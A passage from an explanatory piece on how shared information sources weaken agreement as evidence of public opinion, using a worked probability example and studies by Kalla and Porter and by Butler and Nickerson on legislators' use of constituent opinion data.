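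The analyst and the councillors may share a source. Suppose a councillor who reads local posts every evening believes that most residents want the charge. The analyst then reports 57% in favour, and the councillor takes this as proof. But both have been looking at the same unusually keen people, so they make the same mistake.

When a councillor and an analyst read the same local feed, their agreement is weak evidence of what voters think. In a made-up example, the feed shows the true majority on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and each of them reads the feed correctly 90% of the time. Either of them alone is then right 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

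If they had read two unrelated feeds of the same quality, they would both be right on 43.6% of questions and both wrong on 11.6%, so they would be right 79% of the time when they agreed. Because they read the same feed, they are both right on 57% of questions and both wrong on 25%. They agree far more often, but they are right only 70% of the time when they do. Agreement therefore raises the councillor's chance of being right by four points instead of 13.

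A newspaper story that quotes the same posts gives the councillor even less new information, though it will feel like a third opinion. Projection makes this worse, because a journalist who favours the charge will readily believe posts that favour it too.

Even councillors who never open X aren't a fully independent check, because the people who post most about politics probably also write more letters and go to more meetings. The analyst can get a better check by asking councillors where their impressions come from. A councillor who has spent the month knocking on every door in a few streets has evidence that doesn't depend on who chose to speak, although those streets may not resemble the rest of the city.

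### Accurate figures that few politicians opened

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tested what politicians do with good estimates of public opinion. They built a website that showed state legislators what people in their district thought about issues such as immigration, the minimum wage and abortion. The figures came from the 2016 edition of the survey that Broockman and Skovron had used. They tested the design on current and former legislators, then invited 2,346 sitting legislators to use the website.

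In the first experiment, only 11% of the legislators looked at the data, even after three rounds of emails and a round of phone calls. Democrats were more likely to log in than Republicans (14% against 8%), so Republicans, whose errors were larger in the earlier surveys, made less use of the data. In the second experiment, 2.3% of the legislators looked at the data.

The legislators who did look were no better at judging their constituents' opinions. For comparison, Kalla and Porter gave some legislators figures for their whole region instead of their district, and each legislator saw data on only four of the eight issues. In a later survey, legislators in the first experiment were off by an average of 18 points on issues where they had received district figures, 16 where they had received regional figures and 18 where they had received none. Kalla and Porter marked the answers against the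 website's own estimates, so legislators only had to remember the number to score well.

This is weaker evidence than the low number of logins, because only 22% of the legislators who had opened the site, about 57 people, answered the later survey, and the results are compatible with an improvement of up to 6 points. Kalla and Porter suggest that legislators may care more about influential constituents than about the average one, or may see themselves as taking part in a national argument between the parties. Legislators could also have read the figures and not believed them.

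Legislators may have had less to gain from the data than the 18-point errors suggest, because a politician can misjudge the size of a majority and still vote with it. On issues where at least 55% of the district was on one side, the legislators' own position matched the majority's about 80% of the time, whether or not they had the data.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a one-off tax rebate that the state legislature was about to consider, and gave the results to some of its members. Those members then voted more in line with their districts than members who received nothing. The rebate was a minor issue on which few legislators had a fixed position, and they received a single figure shortly before the vote. Kalla and Porter offered a website with figures on national issues that legislators had been arguing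 about for years. A congestion charge that divides the council along party lines would be more like those national issues, and councillors who have already made up their minds may never open the analyst's report.
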